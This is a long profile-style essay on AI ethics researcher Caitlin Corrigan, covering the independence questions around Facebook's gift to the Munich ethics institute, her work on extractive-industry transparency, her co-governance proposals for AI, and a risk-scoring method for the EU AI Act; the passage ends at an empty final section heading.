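# Caitlin Corrigan on AI ethics and governance

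## Corrigan's role at the Munich institute and the question of its independence

Caitlin C. Corrigan is a public policy researcher and the executive director of the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). The institute opened in October 2019 and studies how people should build, use and govern AI. Corrigan holds a doctorate in public and international affairs from the University of Pittsburgh and came to AI from research on how companies treat the places where they operate, including mining regions. Her fieldwork in Southern Africa dealt with corporate social responsibility, natural resource management and community development. She has also worked for local and international non-governmental organisations through her own Research Group for Sustainable Impacts, which designs data collection and evaluation systems.

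According to her staff profile, IEAI's *Caitlin Corrigan, Ph.D*, she is responsible for developing and coordinating all of the institute's research and administration, and for building its network of outside partners. She has also led several projects as principal investigator. A biography for a September 2025 panel, IEAI's *Thinking about Ethical Use of AI in the Military*, adds that she has overseen the research agenda since the institute opened. It also mentions the Responsible AI Network – Africa, which she co-founded.

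The institute's director, Christoph Lütge, has held TUM's Peter Löscher chair of business ethics since 2010. Announcing the institute for Facebook, its first funder, Quiñonero Candela (2019) wrote in *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute* that Lütge would lead it and, with an advisory board, identify research questions and convene researchers. Roughly, Lütge is responsible for the institute's direction and speaks for it in public, while Corrigan runs the programme of projects and partnerships. Both jobs involve the research agenda, and the published descriptions do not make clear who has final authority over a project or a funder.

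Corrigan also edits the institute's Research Brief series, short papers on questions in AI ethics. She edited *The Elgar Companion to Applied AI Ethics* (Edward Elgar, November 2024) with Lütge, Alexander Kriebitz and Raphael Max, and the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab lists her as a co-editor of the AI & Human Rights Index. IEAI's selected list of *Academic Publications* includes eight of her titles, and she has co-authors or co-editors on seven of them (Lütge on five). The exception is a 2022 chapter on co-governance, the sharing of rule-making or enforcement between the state and bodies outside it.

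Two terms recur throughout her work: "responsible AI" and the "risk-based approach" of the EU AI Act. Responsible AI means building and using AI so that developers and users foresee its harms and limit them, and so that someone answers for the harm that still occurs. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, is risk-based because it imposes stricter duties on uses that could do more harm. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places heavy duties, including risk management and human oversight, on "high-risk" uses in areas such as hiring and credit. It requires disclosure for chatbots and some AI-generated content, adds no new duties for most other uses, and has separate rules for general-purpose models.

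### The Facebook gift

Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, confirmed the company's support for the institute at a technology conference in Munich in January 2019. Facebook committed $7.5 million over five years, which IEAI's *Facebook supports research at TUM* gives as 6.5 million euros. Facebook called this an "initial" grant and said that the institute would look for other backers. TUM's announcement described a financial gift "without further specifications". When the institute opened in October, TUM used stronger wording in its press release, describing a donation "not subject to any conditions or expectations". AIwire reprinted the release as *TUM Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence Officially Opened* (2019).

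Politicians asked about this almost at once. Verena Osgyan, a Green member of the Bavarian state parliament, wanted to know how TUM would protect the institute from its funder. The state science ministry's reply is in Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 23. Januar 2019* (2019). The ministry said that the institute would be fully independent in its research priorities, its teaching and its choice of partners, and that Facebook could exert no influence. It pointed to two safeguards, an independent international advisory board and TUM's code of conduct for fundraising. The institute would sit inside the Munich Center for Technology in Society, an existing TUM centre with 58 research staff, and would get researchers and a managing director of its own. (Corrigan's post looks like the one the ministry had in mind, though the details were still open.)

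In July Osgyan asked for the wording of the contract, which the ministry did not have. Its answer, in Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019* (2019), repeats the January assurance almost word for word, but now attributes to TUM the claim that Facebook had set no requirements. The federal government had replied to the Left Party in February, in Deutscher Bundestag's *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence an der TU München* (2019), that it had no information about the agreement, that private money does not in itself call academic independence into question, and that the university was responsible for protecting academic freedom. The only official assurances of independence therefore came from the Bavarian ministry, which did not have the contract.

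According to Kayser-Bril, in *How Big Tech Charms and Bullies European Politicians, Journalists and Academics*, the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* later investigated the contract and found that Facebook had reserved the right to withhold the money from one year to the next if it disliked the institute's personnel. Christian Kreiss, a professor at Aalen University of Applied Sciences, described a more specific term in *Der Tagesspiegel*: TUM would need Facebook's prior written approval to appoint a different director. The two accounts may describe the same clause, but either one is hard to reconcile with a gift free of conditions.

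### The critics and the replies

Most of the criticism came before anyone outside had seen the contract, and it mainly concerned motive. Chris Köver's Netzpolitik article, *Warum Facebook ein Institut für Ethik in München finanziert*, called the gift a successful piece of marketing. Julia Powles, a scholar of technology law, told Williams (2019), in *Will a £6m Facebook grant compromise the independence of a pioneering new...*, that some of the hardest ethical problems in AI lay with Facebook itself, so paying for research that "helps insulate" its business model was a smart strategy. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the EU's expert panel on AI ethics guidelines, said in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) that TUM had done "great damage to its reputation". He also made a broader accusation of "ethics washing",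 in which companies cultivate ethical debate to put off binding law.

Others were more measured. In Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019), Virginia Dignum, who had worked with Lütge on guidelines for AI, warned universities about ethics washing but said she knew too little about the Munich institute to judge it. Raja Chatila, a robotics researcher in Paris, thought industry could legitimately pay for ethics research as long as nobody treated the payment as "absolution".

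In response, Lütge told Times Higher Education that there were "clear statements" on paper that the institute could spend the money on any research it liked, and that he would not have accepted it otherwise. He also said that no Facebook employee would sit on the advisory board. Even if Facebook wanted a better reputation, he argued, the arrangement would not be unethical if the research also made algorithms fairer or safer for many people, because the outcome is what counts. He added that Facebook could not simply hand over the money and then ignore the findings.

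The outcome argument is a fair reply to people who object only to Facebook's motives, but it is much weaker against Metzinger, who objects to the outcomes themselves. If a well-funded ethics institute makes legislators feel that the problem is being handled, they may not pass a law they otherwise would have, and counting the institute's good papers would not reveal that loss. Lütge answered that Facebook had made clear it would accept government oversight. In DWIH New York's *An Interview with Christoph Lütge*, he preferred to be cautious about regulation and start with ethical guidelines, although he also thought that the EU's data protection law, once revised, could serve as a model elsewhere. None of these replies addresses the reported personnel clause.

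### Money, appointments, agenda, publication

"Independence" covers several things here, and a funder can control one of them without touching the rest.

If the press accounts are right, Facebook could stop paying after any year, which weakens one of Lütge's better arguments. He had pointed out that the grant would pay for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers on temporary contracts, not permanent chairs, so the institute would have less need of a second grant and less reason to avoid annoying Facebook. That argument assumes the five years of funding are secure. With a yearly right to stop paying, Facebook would decide every year whether to continue, and researchers on short contracts would have the most to lose.

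Appointments are the more serious matter. Facebook's veto over the director's successor covers only one job, but the director helps choose the research questions and the people who work on them. Facebook also wouldn't need to pressure anyone. If it likes the current director's outlook, it only has to make sure the next one is at least as congenial. Lütge may well have held his views on regulation long before the gift, and nothing suggests he changed them because of it, but that won't reassure critics who think funders exert influence by selecting people. However, there is no published account of Facebook using the veto, and Lütge remains the director.

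The reported terms do not directly cover the research agenda. Facebook did say it would "help offer an industry perspective on academic research proposals", and Williams noted that the proposal stage is one of the most influential in research. A TUM spokesperson replied that researchers were free to ignore the advice. The first six projects, worth about 2.3 million euros together, give some evidence of how this worked in practice. Two of them concerned social media. One set out to model how hate speech and fake news spread, with the platforms' algorithms as a probable cause, and to ask who bears responsibility. A sponsor worried about criticism would be unlikely to choose such a project. The other studied whether automated messages might persuade people who spread fake news to reconsider, and so sought a remedy in users' behaviour. Another project dealt with regulating and certifying AI software.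 The list does not suggest that Facebook controlled the institute's research, though outsiders cannot know which proposals failed or were never written.

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Abdalla and Abdalla argue that looking for direct interference misses the problem, because ties to large technology companies amount to a conflict of interest "regardless of intentions". They counted the computer science faculty who had ever worked for or taken money from such a company, and did a separate count for those with at least one publication on AI ethics. They think these ties help explain why so much research on fairness treats social problems as technically fixable. One of the Munich projects, which aimed to turn ethical theories into driving software, fits that description. But a technical university would probably have started such a project whoever funded it, and a pattern across a discipline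 cannot show what effect one grant had at a single institute.

The institute's case for independence is strongest on publication. Facebook told Williams that the researchers would not have to report to the company on the selection or publication of their work, and no reported clause contradicts this. Researchers could still censor themselves, which is hard for outsiders to detect and sometimes hard for the researchers to notice. Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues warn in *When There’s no Fun in Funding* that ethicists on such projects may not be in a position to notice that a funder's interest in ethics is superficial or manipulative.

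### Independence in the institute's own account

The institute marked its first anniversary with a Research Brief, IEAI's *AI Ethics* (2020). For the brief, it asked project leaders, network partners and guest speakers six open-ended questions, and 19 experts replied. They broadly agreed that the field needs engineers, lawyers and social scientists to work together, and many thought that policymakers knew too little about the technology to write rules that developers could apply. The final question was about the role of academia, and Markus Lienkamp, a TUM professor of automotive technology, answered that universities combine "independence of interests with the competence in concrete implementation". The brief's own text also describes academic research as a source of "independent, unbiased and nuanced" insight.

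Facebook does not appear anywhere in the brief. This is an odd omission, because the brief presents independence as a strength of academia and came out a year into a five-year grant, after a public row over the same issue. The replies cannot make up for this, since the institute chose the respondents from its own circle and six of the 19 had posts at TUM. Lienkamp's remark is better read as a statement of what a university ought to offer. The brief has no named author, so its claims are the institute's, not Corrigan's, although she is connected to it as editor of the series.

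The institute now reports support from corporate partners, research funding agencies, TUM and the Bavarian government, and no longer presents itself as having a single donor. IEAI names Meta (formerly Facebook), Fujitsu, IBM, the reinsurer Munich Re, the testing and certification company TÜV SÜD, the EU's Horizon Europe programme and Germany's federal research ministry among its "past and current" supporters and partners. The list gives no amounts and does not separate past from current, so it is unclear from the list whether Meta still funds the institute. If the 2019 grant ran to schedule, it ended in 2024. Having more funders makes the institute less vulnerable to any one of them threatening to withdraw, but it also brings in new interests. A company that sells certification, such as TÜV SÜD, has a stake in how regulators decide to check AI systems, a subject on which the institute publishes.

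Corrigan has made no known statement about the gift or the contract. Coverage of the gift quotes Lütge, TUM and Facebook but not her, and neither of her institute biographies mentions it. She has overseen the institute's research agenda since 2019, so she is likely to know whether Facebook ever offered its "industry perspective" on a proposal, and what the institute did with it.

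## Lessons from mining and supply chains for governing AI

Before Corrigan worked on AI, she studied whether disclosure could improve how governments handle money from oil, gas and mining. She focused on the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), a voluntary international standard for disclosing these revenues that dates from 2002. Companies, civil society groups and governments run this multi-stakeholder initiative jointly, setting its requirements and checking whether members meet them. Corrigan has since recommended multi-stakeholder schemes for some AI products, so the EITI's track record is relevant to her AI proposals.

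### The EITI and the resource curse

The EITI aims to weaken the "resource curse", the tendency of resource-rich countries to have weaker economies or worse government than their wealth would suggest. IIED's *Localising transparency* (2014) lists poor growth, low living standards, corruption and authoritarian politics as the usual symptoms. One common explanation is that officials can easily divert money when it comes from a few large companies and the public never sees it.

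The EITI's remedy is to compare two sets of figures, as Papyrakis, Rieger and Gilberthorpe describe in *Corruption and the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative*. Companies disclose what they paid the government, and the government discloses what it received, so any gap becomes visible. A group drawn from government, industry and civil society oversees the work in each country. A country first commits to the scheme, then becomes a candidate, and finally earns "compliant" status once independent validation shows that it meets the requirements. The EITI's secretariat credits the scheme with helping Nigeria recover almost half a billion dollars in missing oil revenue. But the comparison covers only the collection of money. Officials can also take bribes when they award a mining contract or spend the proceeds, and the scheme has put less emphasis on those stages.

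In *Breaking the resource curse* (2014), which she wrote alone, Corrigan tested the EITI's effects using panel data, which followed about 200 countries over several years up to 2009. She asked whether resource wealth did less damage in EITI countries than elsewhere, not whether those countries were better governed. A member could be poorer and more corrupt than the average non-member and still suffer less from its oil.

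Corrigan found that in EITI countries, resource wealth did less harm to GDP per capita, to the government's capacity to make and carry out sound policies, and to the rule of law. The scheme had little effect on democracy, political stability or corruption. People often promote it as a cure for corruption, so the last result is disappointing, but Corrigan thought it was too early to tell and proposed a similar study in five to ten years. Her caution was reasonable, because few countries could have finished implementing the scheme by 2009. According to *An analysis of the Extractive Industry Transparency Initiative implementation process* (2018), they took 5.7 years on average to get from an official commitment to full implementation.

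Corrigan herself did the later study, *The effects of increased revenue transparency in the extractives sector* (2017). She analyzed data from 1997/98 to 2014 with a fixed effects model, which let her remove lasting differences between countries and measure how each one changed over time. Joining the EITI was associated with significantly higher GDP per capita, but she still found no significant improvement in the control of corruption.

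Papyrakis and his co-authors came to a more favourable view of the EITI's effect on corruption. They looked at yearly changes in corruption between 2002 and 2011, where Corrigan's 2014 study had looked at levels, because they thought that a recent policy could hardly undo the effects of a long history. Leaving out the control variables, their model is:

change in transparency = a + b × (mineral dependence) + c × (mineral dependence × EITI commitment)

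Transparency here means a country's score on Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index, where a higher score means less corruption. In the simplest estimate, the effect of minerals on transparency was −0.147 for countries outside the EITI, and committing to the scheme added 0.160, which cancelled the harm. In an estimate that allowed for income and growth, commitment cancelled about three quarters of the harm. Candidate status had a larger effect than commitment.

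There are reasons to be careful with this result. A country can commit to the EITI years before it publishes a report, so any improvement before then can't come from the cross-check. It may reflect the kind of government that joins, or the goodwill of the experts whose opinions the index is based on. Papyrakis and his co-authors also used a "random effects" model, which copes better with variables that barely change from year to year but makes the strong assumption that a country's unmeasured lasting traits are unrelated to whether it joins. *The Transparency Paradox* argues that corrupt governments join because they care about their reputation with donors and expect more aid in return. If the aid arrives, it could also explain some of the income gains in Corrigan's studies.

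The least encouraging evidence comes from *Energy Governance, Transnational Rules, and the Resource Curse*, in which Sovacool, Walter and colleagues examined the first 16 compliant countries from 1996 to 2014. On most measures these countries did no better during compliance than before it, and they did not outperform other countries, as Hakner (2016) summarises in *Transparency is not a panacea for the resource curse, new study finds*. Together, the studies provide some evidence of an economic benefit, but the effect on corruption remains disputed. Anyone copying the EITI for another industry should expect it to make information public but not count on much more.

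### The case for co-governance

In a 2022 chapter on European policy, Corrigan argued that the state and outside bodies should share the work of AI governance. She was the chapter's sole author, and it appeared in *The 2021 Yearbook of the Digital Ethics Lab*, edited by Jakob Mökander and Marta Ziosi. The EU AI Act was still a proposal at the time.

Software that ranks job applicants shows how co-governance differs from the alternatives. Under self-regulation, the vendors would write a code of conduct and judge their own compliance. Under direct state regulation, an agency would write the requirements, inspect the software and fine offenders. Under co-governance, the law might require an audit. A joint body of vendors, trade unions and researchers might design the test, and independent auditors might run it.

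Corrigan argues that AI is developing faster than the state's capacity to govern it, and that the governance problems it raises are not unique to AI. She concludes that policymakers can adapt mechanisms already in use for services and supply chains. This conclusion also depends on those mechanisms having worked reasonably well where they were first used, so the EITI's record matters here.

One of her three recommendations is education that leads to accreditation. To give an example that is not hers, a university might teach engineers to test hiring software for discrimination, and a state-recognised professional body might accredit those who pass an exam. An employer who knows nothing about machine learning could then ask for an accredited tester, and the body could revoke the accreditation of anyone who approved software without testing it. This would help with the shortage of expertise,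 but an accredited engineer employed by a vendor would still have a reason to please the vendor.

For lower-risk products, Corrigan recommends labels run jointly by several kinds of stakeholder. One example, though not Corrigan's own, is the Forum on Information and Democracy's (2024) plan for a voluntary AI certification mechanism. It has criteria for both the company and the AI system, and it deals separately with who sets the standard, who certifies, who monitors and who pays. Under such a scheme, the maker of a writing assistant could apply for the label, pass an assessment and advertise the result, but would lose the label if it failed later checks. Who pays matters because a certifier that depends on applicants' fees has a reason to be lenient.

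Corrigan thinks higher-risk systems need legal control points, stages at which a system must meet a legal requirement before it can go further. The EU AI Act now provides an example. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that once a provider has met the Act's duties for high-risk systems, the CE mark shows that the system conforms. A vendor could not lawfully sell its applicant-ranking software in the EU without passing this point. However, vendors of hiring software carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so the control depends partly on the company being assessed.

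### Testing the argument

There is plenty of evidence that governments struggle to keep up with AI. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) of the University of Pennsylvania point out that new AI PhDs can earn as much as $800,000 in the private sector, which few agencies could match. They add that a few generalists would not be enough, because hospitals and banks use AI so differently. In the EU, the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but nearly two years later CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) described the Union as still "deep in the implementation process", especially for high-risk systems.

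But CERRE also connects the Act to a wider dispute about Europe's competitiveness, which led to the "Digital Omnibus on AI", a package of amendments that affects how the high-risk requirements apply. Some of the uncertainty is therefore political, and handing work to private bodies would not resolve it. A lack of expertise also doesn't show that the state should step back. *Scoping AI Governance* concludes instead that policymakers should take a "front-and-centre role" because they have duties to the public and can intervene across a whole system.

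The claim that AI's problems are not unique is true of some of them. A company that uses AI, like a phone maker that buys cobalt, often depends on suppliers whose practices it can't see. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, distinguishes between systems that a company builds in-house, systems that use another firm's model through a software interface, and systems that a supplier builds or adapts for a customer. Responsibility gets harder to assign as more firms are involved, as it does in other supply chains.

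An EITI report compares two sums of money, but an inspector of an AI model would have no such simple quantity to compare. Hadfield and Clark (2026) stress in *Regulatory Markets* that developers cannot test a model for every use customers will find. Customers can also change the product. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, cites a finding by the nonprofit Palisade Research that it cost around $200 to remove the safety guardrails from even the biggest of the openly released models it worked on. Buyers would learn very little about the altered model from a label on the original. Labels could still work for AI, but they would have to cover a particular version in a particular use, and someone would have to check again after each significant change.

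Doubts about multi-stakeholder schemes themselves are a stronger objection to Corrigan's conclusion. A firm can ignore a voluntary standard or choose the least demanding standards body. Firms can also capture a scheme from the inside. Mueller and Yoo, who favour private standards, explain that large companies employ specialists who work only on standards and can respond to every proposal, while a charity may not have the money to attend. Outsiders may also fail to notice that a technical design choice favours the industry. Critics of the EITI have raised similar concerns. Papyrakis and his co-authors cite Kolstad and Wiig's warning that members of the multi-stakeholder group may be involved in patronage, and a complaint from the campaign group Global Witness that civil society can have rather little input.

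Corrigan replies that co-governance needs the backing of the state to be legitimate. This answers the worry about voluntary standards well, because a state can make a scheme compulsory and punish firms that ignore it. State backing also connects the rules to elected government, but it does less to prevent capture. If companies dominate the committee that writes a test, official approval gives their test more authority without making it better, so the state also has to pay for weaker groups to take part and keep enough experts of its own to reject a bad draft. The EU is already dealing with this problem. It has strong reasons to leave the technical detail of the AI Act to private standards bodies, but it also wants control because the detail is politically charged. *European standardization in flux* (2026) examines the hard and soft means by which the European Commission tries to influence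 how these bodies operate and what they produce.

### Three newer proposals

Mueller and Yoo would give the state a smaller part than Corrigan does. They want open, multi-stakeholder bodies to write voluntary standards. They call this a "second-best" solution, one with faults that they think still compares well with regulation in practice. They rely on the threat of regulation to counter weak standards, since firms that expect a harsh law if they behave badly have a reason to behave well. They cite research on corporate environmentalism that supports this. American firms also remain subject to ordinary law on discrimination and negligence, whatever standard they adopt, and a court may treat compliance with a respected standard as evidence of reasonable care.

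The threat of a law works only while firms believe it. They have little to fear from a government that has promised not to regulate AI or lacks the staff to do so. This is why Corrigan's division by risk looks safer. A weak label on a writing assistant does limited damage, but a weak voluntary standard for software that decides who gets a loan could harm many people before the threat had any effect.

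The Harvard chapter uses "co-governance" for something more demanding. It calls for ordinary citizens to hold part of the decision-making authority, have some power over the agenda, and stay involved for months or years. Its best example is participatory budgeting in Porto Alegre, Brazil. Each year, more than 14,000 of the city's 1.3 million people took part in meetings that decided how to spend over 10% of its budget. The chapter reports less corruption there and less capture by special interests.

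The chapter's examples from AI are much thinner. One is a US government request for comment on open models, which drew 332 responses. People who send in comments have no share in the decision and no control over the agenda, so the request doesn't meet the chapter's own definition. Porto Alegre's residents knew their streets and drains better than any official did, and the equivalent local knowledge is harder to identify for a general-purpose model. Still, the chapter shows a weakness in schemes that rely on organised stakeholders, because a civil society group with a seat on a committee may have no mandate from the people the software affects.

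Hadfield and Clark come closest to what Corrigan wants for higher-risk systems. In their "regulatory markets", the government sets an outcome, such as non-discrimination in hiring, and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve it. Companies must then buy the services of a licensed regulator. A private regulator for banks might build software that continually samples transactions and audits the banks' AI systems. Companies can't opt out, and because elected governments choose the outcomes, private experts don't decide what counts as fair.

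The proposal's weak point is that companies would choose and pay the firms that regulate them. Hadfield and Clark rely on government licensing and audits to stop these private regulators from competing by being lenient. The government would therefore need some of the expertise that it lacks, and that lack was the reason for the scheme. (Clark also works for Anthropic, an AI developer that such a market could cover.) Even so, auditing a dozen regulators is easier for an agency than inspecting thousands of AI systems, and the proposal is more specific about state backing than a general appeal to legitimacy is.

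### AI in the mines

Corrigan has also returned to her original subject through research on AI in the extractive industries. IEAI's *The Potential for AI in the Extractive Industries to Promote Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) describes a project that she led with fellow TUM researchers Svetlana Ikonnikova and Walter Timo de Vries, and that involved partners in Texas and at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology. The project produced an institute brief, Corrigan and Laye's *The Use of AI in the Mining Industry* (2022), and a journal article, Corrigan and Ikonnikova's *A review of the use of AI in the mining industry* (2024).

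According to the brief, companies already use machine learning to find deposits, and self-driving haulage trucks have cut operating costs by 15%. Sensors can warn of toxic gas before anyone enters a tunnel. Governments could use satellite images to spot illegal mines without relying on what companies report. But Corrigan and Laye warn that poorer governments may be unable to afford such tools, so AI could make the resource curse worse in the countries that already suffer most from it. Cheaper extraction could benefit coal mining as well as the mining of copper and cobalt for clean energy. Security cameras at mines could also end up being used to watch workers and nearby villagers.

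In their article, Corrigan and Ikonnikova propose "multi-objective optimisation" as a way towards more ethical and sustainable mining. This means choosing a plan based on several goals at once, such as profit, environmental protection and the welfare of local people. A simple version scores each plan on every goal, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. Changing the weights can change which plan wins, even when the data and the algorithm stay the same. In an invented example, plan A scores 10 for profit and 2 for the environment, while plan B scores 6 and 7. If profit gets a weight of 0.8 and the environment 0.2, plan A wins by 8.4 to 6.2. With equal weights, plan B wins by 6.5 to 6.

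Corrigan and Laye raised this difficulty in 2022 when they asked who would be accountable for the priorities in such a system. They want workers, policymakers and the surrounding community involved, and they advise companies that plan to use more invasive tools to work with local people to "gain acceptance". Acceptance is a modest aim, since a company can seek it after it has fixed the weights. Countries in the EITI already have a group where government, companies and civil society discuss mining revenue, and the same group could debate the weights before the company runs the model.

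## Assessing the risks of AI systems under the EU AI Act

In June 2022, fourteen months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, Christoph Lütge, Ellen Hohma, Auxane Boch, Franziska Poszler and Corrigan proposed a way for companies to score the ethical risks of AI systems. *On a Risk-Based Assessment Approach to AI Ethics Governance* (2022), which IEAI announced as the first in a new series of white papers, calls the method a "blueprint" that needs more work before companies can use it. Whoever sets the weights in this kind of scoring can decide the result, as in a mining company's model for choosing between plans. The five share credit for the whole paper, so there is no way to tell which ideas are Corrigan's.

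### The gap in the 2021 proposal

The Commission's proposal had four risk levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Lütge and colleagues complained that suppliers had no concrete instructions for working out a system's risk level. A supplier that overestimated the risk might hold back a useful product, and one that underestimated it might release a dangerous product with too little regulation. The proposal also required risk assessment for high-risk systems without specifying a method.

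The complaint about the missing method is the stronger of the two. The proposal classified systems largely by list, and the white paper itself notes that AI used in education, credit scoring or law enforcement automatically counted as high-risk. A company selling exam-marking software could find its risk level by reading the list. But it would then have had to identify and reduce the software's risks, and the proposal offered little help with that.

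According to the white paper, the existing tools did not fill the gap either. Technical toolkits such as IBM's AI Fairness 360, which looks for bias in data and models, mostly dealt with one principle at a time. The frameworks from governments and international bodies were too broad to apply. Results often went to managers and never reached the developers who could fix the problem, and users rarely had a say.

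### Scoring a driverless car

The method starts with a qualitative checklist, for which Lütge and colleagues suggest the EU's existing Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. The provider then begins the first of three steps, the "granular" assessment. This questionnaire covers seven requirements from the EU's expert group on AI: human control, technical safety, privacy, transparency, fair treatment of different groups, effects on society and the environment, and accountability. Each requirement has sub-categories, each of which the provider rates on six points.

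Three of the points make up "risk intensity". Prevalence is how widespread the consequences would be, magnitude is how badly they would affect the people concerned, and probability is how likely they are. The other three make up "reaction demand", the need for the provider to act. Proximity is how strongly the provider perceives the harm, social discourse is how important society considers a response, and temporal immediacy is how urgent the response is. (In places the paper has "reaction probability" instead of "reaction demand", which is confusing because this half of the score does not measure how likely the harm is.)

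The provider rates each point on a scale, for example from low to high, and adds up the ratings:

risk intensity = prevalence + magnitude + probability

reaction demand = proximity + social discourse + temporal immediacy

Reaction Urgency Index = risk intensity + reaction demand

The paper's example, autonomous vehicles, draws on a workshop with experts and covers only technical robustness and safety. Risk intensity is high because such a complex system can fail in many ways and an accident could injure many people. Reaction demand is also high because the public would react strongly, so the index is high too.

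Lütge and colleagues give no numbers and do not rate the car on the other six requirements. The table below continues their example with invented ratings from 1 (low) to 3 (high). To keep it short, it covers only three requirements, with one harm for each, and leaves out the sub-categories.

| Requirement and harm | Prevalence | Magnitude | Probability | Intensity | Proximity | Discourse | Immediacy | Demand | Index |
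|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: the car crashes | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| Privacy: cameras record passers-by | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Accountability: nobody accepts liability | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 10 |

The second step turns the scores into a heat map, the "Risk Reaction Urgency Matrix", in which a darker blue means a higher index. For this car, safety would be the darkest cell, with privacy and accountability much paler. An engineer could quickly see where to start work, which a single score for the whole car would not show. The map would also help with the problem of results that never reach developers, provided the company gives it to them.

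In the third step, the provider places the whole system in one of three categories. For a low-stakes system, the provider might only have to reassess the risks and report regularly. A medium-stakes system could require a participatory design process or regular monitoring by the authorities. For a high-stakes system, the authorities might monitor it or work out countermeasures with the provider.

The paper does not specify the boundaries between categories or how to combine the scores. If 6 to 9 were low, 10 to 13 medium and 14 to 18 high, the car would be a medium-stakes product based on the average of its three indices, 12.7, but high-stakes based on its worst score, 17. Using the worst score seems more sensible, since good privacy protection does not make a crash less deadly, but many complex products would then fall into the top category. Even if the category were agreed, the consequences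 would be unclear, because monitoring by the authorities is an option for both medium and high stakes.

### Where ethical risk and legal class diverge

The index records how serious and urgent an ethical problem looks to the person rating it. A system's class under the AI Act is a legal status that depends mainly on what the system is for. The index score does not add or remove legal duties.

The driverless car illustrates the difference. Under the Act as adopted, a car's safety software can count as high-risk, but almost none of the Act's high-risk requirements apply to it directly, because the EU regulates vehicles through a separate law on vehicle approval. Even if a car got the highest possible index, most of its manufacturer's duties would still come from that law.

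For companion chatbots, the gap between the Act's risk category and an assessor's own rating may be wider. Thomas Maak, a professor at the University of Queensland, said at the institute's 2026 forum that the psychological effects of "grief bots" and romantic AI are poorly understood, according to IEAI's *TRAIF 2026 Impulse Session*. Unless such a product also falls under a ban or a high-risk use, the Act mainly requires that people be told they are talking to a machine. A careful assessor could still rate the possible harm to a lonely user as severe.

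A system can also be in a high legal risk class but pose little ethical risk. Software that sorts job applications by file type is used in hiring, one of the Act's high-risk areas, but it is unlikely to hurt anyone. Article 6 of the adopted Act has an exemption for such cases. Unless a system profiles people, its provider can conclude that it poses no significant risk despite being in a listed area, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task.

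This exemption makes the white paper's concern about misclassification more relevant than it was in 2021, because a provider's own assessment of the risk can now change a system's legal class. Liberties' *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025) opposes any attempt to widen the exemption in the name of simplification. A method like the white paper's could help a provider justify using the exemption, but it could equally make a decision that suits the provider look as if it had been calculated.

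### Rights, judgement and self-assessment

Some critics reject the risk-based approach because it seems to let benefits outweigh rights. A city might defend face recognition in public squares because it helps find missing children, even though the same cameras can track people on their way to a protest. Taken strictly, this objection would also rule out limits that European law already allows, since governments may limit most rights when the limit is proportionate to a legitimate aim. The Act also bans some practices outright, whatever benefits a provider claims for them.

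The white paper partly avoids this objection. Its six points come from Wernaart's 2021 score for the "moral intensity" of a situation, in which magnitude meant the sum of harms and benefits. Lütge and colleagues dropped the benefits from their description, so a product doesn't get a lower index for being useful. But adding up the ratings still allows one to offset another, so a grave violation that affects few people and attracts little attention could get a moderate score. Lütge and colleagues ask whether one dimension should be able to offset the other and leave the question for later research. Where fundamental rights are at stake, it would be safer if a severe harm put a system in the top category whatever its other ratings. The scale also has no equivalent of the Act's "unacceptable" level, so no score means that a provider shouldn't build the system at all.

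Another objection is that risk categories are less objective than they look. Even the number of categories varies. The Commission proposed four, the German government's 2020 AI strategy had five, and the white paper has three. An index of 17 looks precise, but it is the sum of six opinions. Lütge and colleagues accept this, saying that the perception of risk depends partly on culture and that they want to keep room for expert intuition. That is reasonable, but two experts may then disagree about the same car, and the method has no procedure for resolving the disagreement. Lütge and colleagues left practical testing for future work. Felländer, Rebane and colleagues (2022) went further in *Achieving a Data-Driven Risk Assessment Methodology for Ethical AI* by evaluating the use of a comparable method.

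Social discourse is the most doubtful of the six ratings, because public attention is a poor guide to harms that the victims can't see. For example, software might unfairly mark down applicants with foreign qualifications. Rejected applicants seldom learn why they failed, so there may be no public discussion. If the software had the same risk intensity as the car's safety problem, 8, but the lowest possible reaction demand, 3, its index would be 11 instead of 17.

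The third objection is that the Act leaves much of the checking to providers, and the white paper does the least to answer it. The paper criticises existing tools because most are for internal self-assessment, so nobody ensures that the company acts on the results. But its own method is also a self-assessment, which practitioners would use "on their own". The authorities might monitor high-stakes systems, but the provider's ratings would determine which systems those are. Proximity makes this worse, because a provider that barely notices the harm it causes would get a lower score as a result.

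One remedy would be to have an independent auditor or the affected people do the rating. Corrigan's co-governance chapter, which the white paper cites in a footnote on managing risks, would support this. acatech's *AI regulation* reports a similar view from experts at Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German AI network. They consider the risk-based approach necessary but insufficient, and also want complaint bodies and clear liability rules. The white paper lists accountability among the things to rate, but does not provide a body to which an injured person could complain.

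The adopted Act goes further, requiring providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and public bodies and some private users to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they use certain systems. In 2025 Liberties was still calling for robust impact assessments and for enforcement of the reporting duty. Vendors of hiring software still assess for themselves whether their products comply, so oversight depends heavily on whether the authorities have the staff to check.

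### The Act as adopted and amended

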